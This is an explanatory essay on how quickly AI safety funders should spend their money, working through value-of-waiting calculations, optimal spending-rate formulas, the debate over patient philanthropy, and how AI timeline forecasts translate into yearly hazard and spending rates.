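# How fast AI safety funders should spend: patient giving and uncertain AI timelines

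## The choice between granting now and investing for later

Philanthropists who fund AI safety, the work of keeping very capable AI systems from causing catastrophe, have to decide when to spend their money as well as what to spend it on. A dollar granted now funds research, policy work or training right away. A dollar invested in the stock market will probably grow over ten years, but by then AI may have changed the world so much that the money comes too late.

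A few large donors supply most AI safety funding, and most of them got rich from technology shares. The biggest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving is expected to give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, as that fund's main donor. Founders and staff of AI companies have promised much more.

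### What a funder has to estimate

The spending rate is the share of a funder's capital that it grants in a year. A foundation with $10 billion that grants $500 million has a rate of 5%, which is about the legal minimum for American foundations. A funder's rate can be lower than its stated intentions suggest. *When should an effective altruist donate?*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which had potential assets of $11 billion and was granting a little over $200 million a year. That is a rate of about 2%, even though the foundation was trying to spend down its capital quickly.

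The right spending rate depends partly on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, chose this term over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. He explained that a system could speed up science enormously, or make mass surveillance cheap, while lacking many human abilities. A funder who watched only for AGI might miss such a system.

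The choice depends on a funder's whole probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, not only the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, under a demanding definition, would exist before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

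Other forecasters expect much less time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the three forecasters gave a 60% chance that AI will have fully automated coding at the leading company by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. That milestone is easier than AGI, and the forecast assumes that AI progress is as fast as technically feasible, so the two sets of numbers do not measure quite the same thing. The difference between them is still large enough to change whether a funder should grant now or invest for later.

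Some people who expect AI soon also expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress becomes very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the reasoning. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effort that AI systems could supply is growing perhaps 25-fold a year. AI's growth has little effect on total effort while AI does a tiny share of the work. Once the AI share rivals the human share, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate. The paper's forecast is a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

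The last thing to estimate is how quickly the returns to grants diminish. A sensible funder pays for the best projects first, so each further dollar in the same year achieves less. Economists write the rate of this decline as η (eta), and commonly assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the year's spending raised to the power −η. Doubling a year's spending then halves the value of the next dollar if η = 1, reduces it to about 71% if η = 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if η = 0.

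### A dollar today against a dollar in ten years

Take one dollar and hold it for t years at a yearly return of r, after inflation. It grows to (1 + r)^t. Now multiply by p, the chance that the money can still serve its purpose at the end, and by q, the good that a dollar granted then would do relative to a dollar granted today:

value of waiting = (1 + r)^t × p × q

Above 1, holding the dollar does more good. Below 1, the funder should grant it now.

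Suppose a dollar is invested for ten years at a 7% return and grows to $1.97. A 60% chance that it is still usable reduces its expected value to $1.18. If later grants do 80% as much good per dollar as present ones, waiting does 0.94 times as much good as granting the dollar now. Granting now is slightly better, but a small change in any one input would reverse the answer or widen the gap.

| Input changed, others as above | Value of waiting | Better choice |
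|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | Grant now |
| Return of 8% | 1.04 | Hold |
| Return of 5% | 0.78 | Grant now |
| 65% chance of still being usable | 1.02 | Hold |
| 50% chance of still being usable | 0.79 | Grant now |
| Later grants worth 90% as much | 1.06 | Hold |
| Later grants worth 70% as much | 0.83 | Grant now |

Investing breaks even with granting now at a return of 7.6%, a 64% chance of staying usable, or later grants worth 85% as much. No funder knows any of these that precisely. The result is close to 1 because the two losses together take away about 7% a year, almost exactly what the investment earns.

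The 7% return is MacAskill's figure for the real return on the S&P index of American shares over the past hundred years, and he thinks future returns will almost certainly be lower. He suspects that investment growth, which gets the most attention, is the least important part of the comparison. Thirty years at 7% multiplies a donation by about 7.5, but differences between charitable programmes can be much larger. In his example, saving a life costs about $3,500 through malaria nets and about $7 million through extra spending by the American government. A donor who learns of a difference that large while waiting gains far more than from investment returns. But that argument is about learning over decades, and a funder with short AI timelines may not have that long.

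Timelines affect the choice through p. If money becomes useless to the cause on the day very capable AI arrives, the expert survey's figures put p at at least 80%, because they give a chance of arrival within ten years below 20%. With the other inputs unchanged, waiting is then worth 1.26 or more. If the cut-off is instead the AI Futures forecaster's coding milestone, p is at most 20% and waiting is worth no more than 0.31. A funder who uses the survey's figures should hold the dollar, and one who uses the forecaster's should grant it today, even if they disagree only about when AI arrives. The assumption that money becomes useless on arrival is disputed, and a funder who rejects it gets a higher p from the same timelines.

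The relative value of later grants, q, is harder to estimate because it can rise or fall. Other donors may fund the best projects first, which lowers it, but better knowledge and new organisations raise it. MacAskill's "watch then pounce" strategy shows that waiting can be better even when opportunities are getting worse on average. In his example, the best grant today has a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that an exceptional opportunity worth 2 appears, and otherwise the best available grant loses a fifth of its value. After seven years, the chance that the exceptional opportunity has appeared is 52%, so a donor who waits for it can expect a value of 1.04, slightly more than from giving immediately.

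The example has no deadline, though. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the money becomes unusable, seven years of waiting are worth at most about 0.8. Waiting longer raises that figure a little, but never much above 1.

Grants earn returns, as investments do, because the people they help go on to help others. MacAskill argues that this does not undermine the comparison between the two, because the donor cannot collect those gains and reinvest them in the best available use. The gains spread through the world and eventually grow at about the rate of the world economy, and a later grant would produce similar gains. He makes an exception for grants that bring in new donors with similar aims, because their money does come back to the cause. Spending on new AI safety researchers and organisations may be another exception.

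### Why the answer is a rate

The formula applies to one dollar at the margin. A funder who applied it to a whole fund would grant everything today if the result were 0.94 and nothing if it were 1.02, which would be absurd because grants have diminishing returns. The first million dollars granted this year goes to the best project available and the five-hundredth million to a much weaker one, so at some point it becomes better to keep the next dollar for a later year.

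A fund that can spend on only two dates, now and in ten years, shows how much difference this makes. With the original inputs of 7%, 60% and 80%, the best plan if η is 0 is to grant the entire fund now. If η is 1, the best plan is to grant 68% now and invest 32%, and if η is 0.5, the split is 69% and 31%. Raising the chance that money stays usable from 60% to 65% reversed the result for a single dollar, but it lowers the share to grant now only to about 65 or 66% in those two cases. Funders on opposite sides of the break-even line may therefore have similar budgets.

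Real funders choose every year instead of twice, so they have to decide what percentage to give each time. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* examines what share of a donor-advised fund to donate each year, given that AI may come soon. The fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, holds the author's earnings from a technology startup. An earlier essay, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, treats all safety donors as one fund and also looks for a spending rate. In its simple model, shorter timelines raise the rate, but never above 5% a year, even when the median arrival date for AI is only ten years away.

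There are also practical limits on how fast a funder can spend, because someone has to find and check each grant and the recipients have to hire. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth. It adds that organisations need calendar time to expand, so it values money they receive today above money they receive in two years. A funder that tried to grant ten years' budget in one year would mostly fund weak projects.

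### Shares that their owners cannot yet sell

Much of the wealth meant for AI safety cannot be granted immediately, unlike the fund considered so far. In a comment under the essay on timelines and urgency, its author cites an estimate that about half the capital of effective altruism, the movement many of these donors belong to, was then too illiquid to spend. By 2026 the largest sums were in shares of AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links a possible $40 billion a year of giving to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but shareholders may not be able to fund grants by selling shares right away, because insiders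 usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell.

The owner of such shares is investing for later whether or not that is the better choice. This also makes spending rates easy to misread. A donor with $1 billion in cash and $9 billion in unsold shares who grants $200 million a year is spending 2% of the total but 20% of the available cash. Someone who sees only the 2% may wrongly conclude that the donor is choosing to wait.

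The value of the shares is uncertain too. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes a spending rate of around 10% a year as plausible for the new donors, which would mean the $40 billion estimate rests on about $400 billion of wealth, but notes that the figure depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything. A 10% chance of an 80% loss reduces the expected value of a pledge by 8%, which is enough to lower a value of waiting from 1.04 to 0.96. Another commenter suggested, however, that safety funding may be less urgently needed if AI stalls badly enough to sink the companies.

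Donors who have cash now have to take this into account, because any pledged shares that become grants will compete with their money for the same projects.

### The dispute in 2026

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, argues for waiting. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value, that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI can do work that now depends on hiring scarce people. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund says MacAskill's draft has a large donor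 giving about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas it would give 30 to 50%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1.5% a year compared with 9 to 15%. Manifund expects money from new donors to grow faster than any one investor's returns, and wants to spend while people still have influence over events. Coefficient Giving is also spending faster, citing shorter timelines and the new money it expects. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, up from $351 million in 2025.

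## The case for patient giving

Forethought's advice to save money depends on what AI will be able to do during an intelligence explosion. An older argument for waiting has nothing to do with AI. It supports patient philanthropy, which means investing most of a charitable fund now to give more later, perhaps decades or centuries later. Most people would rather have a benefit sooner, so financial markets pay extra to anyone willing to wait. A philanthropist has no good reason to care less about people because they live later, and can therefore collect the extra payment without harming the cause, so a dollar invested now will eventually do more good than a dollar granted now.

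Critics dispute every step of this argument. The people who developed it were also thinking more about aid to the poor than about AI safety, which affects how much of it applies to AI safety funding.

### Interest rates and impatience

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, made an early version of the argument in *If More Now, Less Later* (2013). He claimed that if charitable needs will be as great later as they are now, a positive interest rate is enough to make waiting better. Someone who saves a dollar could have spent it on medicine, exercise or new skills that would also have helped them later, so they must expect the financial return to help them more. Hanson applied this to the people charities help. Unless they save nothing and borrow all they can, they must expect a donor to help their future selves more by investing the money and giving them the proceeds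 later than by giving it to them today.

In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, Hanson compared compound interest to a hole in space where every coin thrown in becomes a million coins for strangers on the other side. He wondered why so few people use it. Benjamin Franklin used compound interest this way when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years, though the two funds earned only about 2% a year after inflation.

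Hanson's condition that needs stay as great is demanding, because people get richer in a growing economy and a dollar does less for a richer person. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, dealt with this in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018) by separating growth from impatience. RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which people value a benefit less only because it comes later. Trammell supposed that the market return is 7%. If investors were perfectly patient, this would mean that a given amount of welfare will cost 7% more next year, and a donor would gain nothing by waiting. If investors are impatient at a rate of 2% a year, the cost of welfare rises by only 5%, and a donor without that impatience does about 2% more good for each year of waiting. The gain compounds to 21% after ten years and to about 6.6 times as much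 good after a century.

Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's (2020) podcast interview with Trammell, *How becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, discusses a hundred-year land lease that costs about 90% as much as owning the land. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of its price.

### The Ramsey relation

Economists write the link between interest, impatience and growth as an equation named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on optimal saving in the 1920s:

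interest rate = pure time preference + η × growth

or, in symbols, r = ρ + ηg. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), who use different letters, note that few economists dispute the equation's usefulness for judging social welfare. Trammell's 7% could come from impatience of 2%, growth of 2.5% and an η of 2.

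Savers want compensation for waiting, and also because they will be richer, and so need the money less, when they get it back. Philanthropists need the compensation for growth too, because their recipients will also be richer. A patient philanthropist therefore gains only from the part of the return that compensates savers for impatience.

The bonus is therefore sensitive to η. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* compares a real return of 5.2% a year on global shares with income growth of 2.62% a year for the poorest tenth of the world, and concludes that waiting is better. It assumes an η of 1, which makes the gain about 2.5% a year. With an η of 2, the growth term doubles to 5.24% and the gain disappears.

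It is also uncertain how much of the market return, if any, rewards impatience. A commenter asked Trammell why financial advisers ask clients about their tolerance for risk but never about their impatience. Trammell agreed that this doubt about impatience was the most likely way for his argument to fail. Some economists think that what looks like impatience is mostly uncertainty about whether future payments will arrive. Trammell still thought the balance of evidence favoured real impatience, which in one study explained more of the differences in retirement saving than risk tolerance did. Shares also pay more than safe assets because they can crash, and a patient donor must bear that risk to earn the extra return. The 2% in Trammell's example is an illustration, and the true figure could be much smaller.

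### Whether a philanthropist may be impatient

Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, and Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible". In MacAskill's example, hiding a bomb in the woods set to kill a child in a hundred years seems no less wrong than hiding one set to kill a child next week. One dissenter is Lloyd (2021), who defends in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. In *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, an online discussion of his interview, Trammell accepted that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if ethics turns out to include pure time preference.

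Another objection is that patient giving can override the recipients' wishes. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* imagines a donor with $10 billion who can either give it to poor people now or invest it for them for a century at 7%, when it would be worth $8.68 trillion. Recipients who wanted the larger sum could invest the gift themselves, so a donor who waits is overruling those who would rather spend it on food and medicine. Trammell replied that people discount their own futures and care too little about their descendants, so a donor who wants what is best for all of them should be more patient than the living recipients would like. This makes the poverty version of the argument paternalistic. The objection has less force against AI safety funders, because they pay for research and policy work rather than giving money to the people they aim to help.

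### The best constant spending rate

To set a yearly budget from these considerations, a funder also has to account for diminishing returns. From here on, η again applies to a funder's grants within a year, not to a person's income. The philanthropic discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which the funder should mark down later spending for all reasons combined.

Suppose a funder moves one dollar of grants from this year to next year. The dollar grows by r and the funder marks it down by δ, so the move gains r − δ. If the plan is already the best one, no such move can help, which means that the last dollar granted next year must achieve less than the last dollar granted this year, by exactly r − δ. That happens if the funder grants more next year. When grants grow at a rate g, the value of the last dollar falls by ηg a year, so the best plan has

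growth of grants = (r − δ)/η

This is the Ramsey relation rearranged, with the funder's grants in place of people's consumption. A funder who grants a constant share s of the fund each year has a fund that grows at r − s, and the grants grow at the same rate. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the best spending rate:

s = r − (r − δ)/η

Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, states the same formula as (rη − r + δ)/η. With a return of 5% and a discount rate of 0.5%, the results are:

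| η | Best yearly growth of grants | Spending rate | First-year grants from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25% | 2.75% | $275 million |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% | $50 million |
| 0.5 | 9% | −4% | None |

If η is 2, the value of extra grants in any one year falls quickly, so the funder spreads the money fairly evenly over time. If η is 1, the spending rate equals the discount rate, whatever the return. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also lets the fund spend more in every later year, and the two effects cancel. The funder starts with very small grants that double about every 15 years.

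A negative rate means the funder should keep waiting. With an η of 0.5, the grants ought to grow by 9% a year, but the fund cannot grow by more than 5% even if it grants nothing, so a later starting date is always better. With these values of r and δ, this happens whenever η is 0.9 or less. A funder who took this literally would never give anything. Trammell noticed the same paradox in his own argument and replied that the chance to invest on such good terms must end. Someone may seize the money, the world may end, or investors may become so rich that good investments run out. A funder who gets a negative rate should look for whichever of these will come first and plan to spend before it does.

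All three rates are far below the roughly 5% that American foundations must pay out. They are low because a discount rate of 0.5% implies that the fund can be expected to stay useful for about two centuries. Adding a yearly chance that AI will make the money useless raises δ and therefore the spending rate.

### Funders who differ in patience

The formula assumes that a cause has one funder, or several who coordinate. Most AI safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) and *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) model funders of a public good who have different discount rates. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient funders spend nothing later.

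Suppose an impatient funder has $10 billion and grants 10% of its capital each year, while a patient funder has $100 million and a discount rate of 0.5%. Both earn 5% a year, and η is 1. The patient funder wants their combined grants to equal 0.5% of their combined capital each year. The impatient funder alone already grants almost 20 times that amount, so the patient funder grants nothing and invests everything. After 50 years, the impatient fund has shrunk to about $800 million and the patient fund has grown to more than $1.1 billion. The patient funder should start giving after about 75 years, when total grants have fallen to the level it wants.

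This example assumes that the impatient funder sticks to the 10% plan. In practice, an impatient funder who knows that someone else is saving has less reason to save, and can spend even faster and leave the later years to the patient funder. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage for the impatient. The patient funder can respond only with money that is still unspent. One remedy he considers is for the patient funder, once rich enough, to subsidise the others' later spending.

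Trammell also found that acting patiently matters most for small funders. A patient funder's relative gain from acting patiently, instead of copying the field's higher discount rate, typically grows without limit as its share of the money approaches zero. He concluded that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

Dickens points out that a small funder who cannot coordinate with the others should grant everything if the field as a whole is spending too slowly, and nothing if it is spending too fast. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can change the field's total spending on its own, so it needs the spending-rate formula.

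AI safety funders probably differ more in their timelines than in pure time preference. A funder who expects AI to arrive late behaves like one with a low discount rate and has the same incentive to let others fund the early years. But unlike a discount rate, a forecast can be wrong, and a funder who waits 75 years because of one may find that the need for AI safety work ended decades earlier.

### What goes into the discount rate

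A funder with no pure time preference still has reasons to mark down later spending. Dickens estimated the yearly rate for each of them in 2020:

| Reason | Yearly rate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% | Published risk estimates |
| AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% | Surveys and forecasts available in 2020 |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% | Two of 23 major countries since 1900 |
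| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% | A rough look at old foundations |
| Value drift in an individual | 10% | Surveys of donors in effective altruism |
| Changing opportunities | −10% to 10% | Judgement |

Value drift is the risk that the people who later control a fund will no longer share its founder's aims. For an individual donor, it is the largest clear-cut drawback of waiting and a good reason to hand the money to an institution. The rate for changing opportunities is positive if donors use up the best projects faster than people learn to find better ones, and negative if learning is faster.

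Leaving out changing opportunities, Dickens put the total discount rate for an institution at 0.5% to 2.3%. The upper figures in the table add up to 3.75%, but his 2.3% seems to use an AI rate of 1.78% from expert surveys instead of the 3% implied by a forecasting site. Including opportunities, his best guess was 0.5% to 1% for donors to global poverty and a negative rate for more neglected causes, where there is more to learn. He concluded that donors to neglected causes should delay most of their spending. But this depends on η. With a discount rate of −2% and a return of 5%, the formula favors continued waiting if η is 1 and a spending rate of 1.5% if η is 2.

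The extinction rate may also matter less than it appears to. Trammell argued in the same online discussion that an extra 1% yearly chance of extinction should raise interest rates by one percentage point, because lenders want compensation for the chance that they never get to use the money. If that is right, r and δ rise together and the best growth rate of grants stays the same. But markets seem unlikely to price such risks accurately, and a funder who thinks interest rates are too low to reflect them should grant more now.

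Misjudging δ can do serious damage. Dickens suggested that a better estimate might be the most valuable thing effective altruists could fund, though a commenter pointed out that his calculation depended on how much money the fund starts with. It is clearer to express the damage as a share of the fund. When η is 1 and the true δ is 0.5%, spending 0.8% a year is as bad as losing 12% of the money on the first day. Spending 5% a year is as bad as losing nearly all of it, because grants stay flat when they should have been doubling every 15 years. If the true δ is 5% and the funder spends 0.5% a year, that is as bad as losing about three-quarters of the fund. Funders who disagree about when AI will arrive can easily differ by a factor of ten in δ.

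Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on donations. Its 2020 report, *Investing to give*, compares giving at two dates directly, without using a discount rate. A hypothetical donor with $1 million either gives it away now or invests it for ten years before giving it away. The model multiplies the same three factors as the value-of-waiting formula, (1 + r)^t × p × q. In the model, investing had a 70% probability of doing more good than giving now, and did nine times as much good on average.

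The average is so high because of a few very good outcomes. The 90% range ran from a tenth as much good to nearly 40 times as much. The top of the range came from experts who thought a decade of research might make giving more than ten times as effective. A funder who finds that implausible has little reason to wait beyond the investment return. Founders Pledge was confident enough to start a Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million, as described in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It also warned that its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million, where diminishing returns within a single year start to matter.

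### Opportunities that disappear

The best projects may be gone by the time a patient donor is ready to pay for them. Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued this at a 2013 event with Hanson, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Investment and Inefficient Charity*. In the 1960s the best buy in charity was childhood vaccination. By 2013 about 80% of children were vaccinated, and the rest were very hard to reach. MacAskill makes a similar point about smallpox, which the world eradicated for about $27 per life saved, far more cheaply than anything achieved so far with polio or measles. New technology also creates new opportunities, but he guesses that this effect is weaker than the loss of old ones.

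*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives an example in which waiting saves fewer lives. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. Invested at 7% a year, it would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century. But if the poorest countries have by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only about 1.2 million lives. The total falls because the cost of saving a life rises by 7.5% a year, faster than the fund grows.

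Trammell answers that the cost of doing good cannot grow faster than investments forever. A donor can always give money to ordinary people, and the cost of doing good that way grows more slowly than investments do, by a margin equal to people's rate of impatience. The most efficient way of doing good cannot stay more expensive than giving people money, so a patient donor must eventually do more good by waiting. That may be true, but it can take more than a century, as the example shows, and AI safety funders cannot count on having that long.

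The evidence from global health does not show opportunities running out quickly. Dickens lists GiveWell's estimates of the cost of doing as much good as saving a life through the best charity. After inflation, that cost fell from about $3,460 in 2013 to about $440 in 2019. Some of the drop may reflect changes in the estimates, and forecasters expected the fall to stop. AI safety has no comparable record, because nobody can measure what it costs to reduce the chance of catastrophe by a given amount.

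### Whether the present is unusually influential

A patient fund would be most valuable when money has an exceptional effect on the future, so if that time is now, funders have no reason to wait. Hanson himself accepted that a time of unusual need or danger would be a good reason to donate immediately. For funders who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe within decades, this exception may matter more than the general argument for waiting.

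MacAskill's essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) started much of the debate. Sceptics argue that if humanity has a long future, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to live at its most important moment. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell compares this to passing a person in need on the street, who is unlikely to be the person in the world your money could help most. The economist Eva Vivalt adds that people throughout history have believed they were living at a special time. She has come to regard her own dislike of giving later as a cognitive bias.

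Extinction risk gives an argument on each side. Dickens calculates that if the yearly risk stays at 0.2%, humanity has a one in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Since people have survived for about 200,000 years, he finds it implausible that the risk could stay so high. Either the risk is much lower than that and the present is fairly ordinary, or the risk is high now and will fall sharply if we get through the next few decades or centuries, which would make the present special. Dickens thought the second view was the most common among effective altruists who focus on the long term.

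Low starting odds are not decisive, because evidence can change them. Suppose a funder starts with a one in 1,000 chance that this century is the most influential of the next thousand, then finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if that is true than if it is false. The chance rises to 9%. Rapid progress in AI is evidence of this kind, though people will disagree about how strong it is. A general feeling that the times are important is much weaker evidence, and Vivalt is right to distrust it.

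An AI safety funder can justify spending now without refuting this argument. A donor open to any cause can save for whichever century proves most important, but a fund dedicated to AI safety can do its work only while the danger from AI remains unsettled, so it must choose between spending in the next few years and spending in the next few decades. At a 5% return, a dollar becomes $1.63 in ten years. If a dollar granted now does twice as much for AI safety as a dollar granted in ten years, granting now is better, even if some later century matters more for humanity.

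The patient view includes a test for when to spend. In March 2020, Trammell thought that patient donors should hold on to their money through the COVID-19 pandemic, because most of the damage would be over within a few years and governments were willing to pay. He wanted donors to wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects. Transformative AI fits that description much better than the pandemic did, so someone who accepts his reasoning could still spend heavily on AI safety today.

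### Who pays for the learning

Better knowledge is the most attractive reason to wait. A donor 200 years ago could not have known to buy bed nets against malaria, because nobody knew what caused the disease. Trammell wrote in 2018 that donors understood the long-run effects of their gifts so poorly that charity was about as likely to do harm as good. He concluded that the prospect of learning should outweigh everything else.

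But learning is a reason to wait only if it will happen whatever the donor does. Founders Pledge calls this exogenous learning, and calls learning endogenous if the donor's own grants bring it about. Exogenous learning happens only because other people pay for research, so if every AI safety funder saved its money until the field understood the problem better, the field would hardly learn anything. *The best reason to give later* concludes that a donor who mainly wants to learn should fund research and exploratory projects before expanding proven programmes.

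When a commenter raised this objection in 2018, Trammell agreed with it "wholeheartedly". He changed his essay to say that the argument from impatience applies to donors who want to improve people's lives at the time they spend the money, but not to research funding. This is a large concession for AI safety, where so much of the spending goes to research. But he did not think that research funders should therefore spend their money immediately. The Global Priorities Institute, where he worked, still had unspent cash while it decided which economists to hire, and he expected better opportunities within a few years.

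*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that even donors who want to influence the distant future spend rather than save. Founders Pledge excluded from its ninefold estimate what it calls investment-like giving, which means grants whose main effect is to make more money or more people available later. It thought these grants could in principle earn at least as much as financial investments.

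MacAskill makes a case for saving, but he worries that giving well on a large scale may depend on years of real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can compress, a concern Forethought lists among the points of its podcast. A funder who waits for the intelligence explosion might then have plenty of money but very little practice at spending it.

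## The arrival of transformative AI as a hazard rate

In 2020, Dickens put the chance that AI makes money useless at no more than 3% a year. Forecasts from 2026 imply arrival rates between about 2% a year and well over 30%. At the high end, AI adds far more to the discount rate than value drift and expropriation do. To use such a forecast in the spending-rate formula, a funder has to convert a probability distribution over arrival dates into a yearly rate.

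### Turning a forecast into a yearly rate

Let S(t) be the chance, as seen from today, that transformative AI has not arrived by time t, and let f(t) be the chance per year that it arrives at time t. The hazard rate is

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The hazard rate is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI arrives during 2032 and a 50% chance that it does not arrive before then. The hazard rate for 2032 is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%, because a funder who reaches 2032 without AI can rule out the earlier arrival dates, which made up half of the original probability.

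The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Then S(t) = e^(−ht), and setting this to one half gives

h = ln 2 / years to the median date

Dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by the median number of years until transformative AI gives a hazard rate of 2.9% a year for a median of 24 years, 6.9% for 10 years and 17.3% for 4 years. These are continuous rates, so the chance of arrival over a full year is slightly lower (15.9% for the four-year median). *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* used the same kind of conversion to get 3% from a median of 2043 for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus.

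Small changes in a short timeline have a large effect on the hazard. Shortening the median from 24 years to 22 adds about 0.3 percentage points to the hazard, but shortening it from four years to two adds 17.

### Spending rates for different timelines

If money becomes useless when AI arrives, the hazard simply adds to the discount rate δ. With a 5% return and 0.5% a year for all other reasons to discount, the formula s = r − (r − δ)/η gives these spending rates:

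| Median arrival | Hazard | Total δ | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 24 years | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 7.4% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 4 years | 17.3% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 17.8% | 11.4% |

For a fund of $10 billion and an η of 1, shortening the median from 24 years to four raises the yearly budget from about $340 million to $1.8 billion.

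The best spending rates for those two timelines differ more than fivefold when η is 1 but less than threefold when η is 2. Each extra percentage point of hazard adds 1/η percentage points to the spending rate. If η is 2, the best rate is halfway between the investment return and the discount rate, so only half of any change in the hazard rate carries through to spending. This is because a funder with strongly diminishing returns loses a lot by crowding its grants into a few years, even if those years are the most likely to matter. A funder with an η of 0.5 loses much less and can follow its timelines closely.

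With a median timeline of about 15 years, the total discount rate equals the 5% return, and the best spending rate is 5% whatever η is. A higher η raises the best spending rate if timelines are longer than this and lowers it if they are shorter.

### If leftover money keeps some value

All the rates in the table assume that a dollar still in the fund when AI arrives does no good. Dickens counted AI as a discount only to the extent that it would lead to extinction or to such abundance that nobody needs money. In other outcomes, he thought it likely that AI could put a funder's savings to good use. Forethought also rejects the idea that AGI is a hard deadline for spending.

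The effect is easiest to calculate when η is 1. In that case, raising grants by 10% does the same amount of good in any year when grants are still useful, so the best plan divides today's fund evenly over its expected useful life. The annual spending rate is one divided by that number of years. With a four-year median, the expected useful life is 5.6 years, which gives the 17.8% in the table. The expected life is longer than the median because AI might take much longer than four years.

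If money stays just as useful for five years after AI arrives and then becomes worthless, its expected useful life rises to 10.5 years and the spending rate falls to 9.6%.

| Years money stays useful after arrival | 24-year median | 10-year median | 4-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 7.4% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 4.4% | 6.5% |

The funder with the shortest timelines would gain the most from knowing what happens to money after transformative AI arrives. For a funder with a 24-year median timeline, even ten extra years change the rate by less than a percentage point.

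In an early draft of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, leftover money had no value in the model, which sometimes spent the entire budget. In the published version, leftover money has value, and the model spends a much smaller share of the budget each decade. The value placed on leftover money also helps explain why MacAskill and Manifund disagree so widely about how much a large donor should give away before the end of 2029, even though both plan for AI arriving soon.

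### The forecasts available in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute survey has the longest timelines of the main recent forecasts. Its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected AGI by 2047, and its median expert expected it by 2050. Both dates assume that AGI comes this century. Including the one-in-five chance that it does not moves the experts' median to about 2057. This lowers the hazard rate from 2.9% to 2.2% and, if η is 1, the spending rate from 3.4% to 2.7%.

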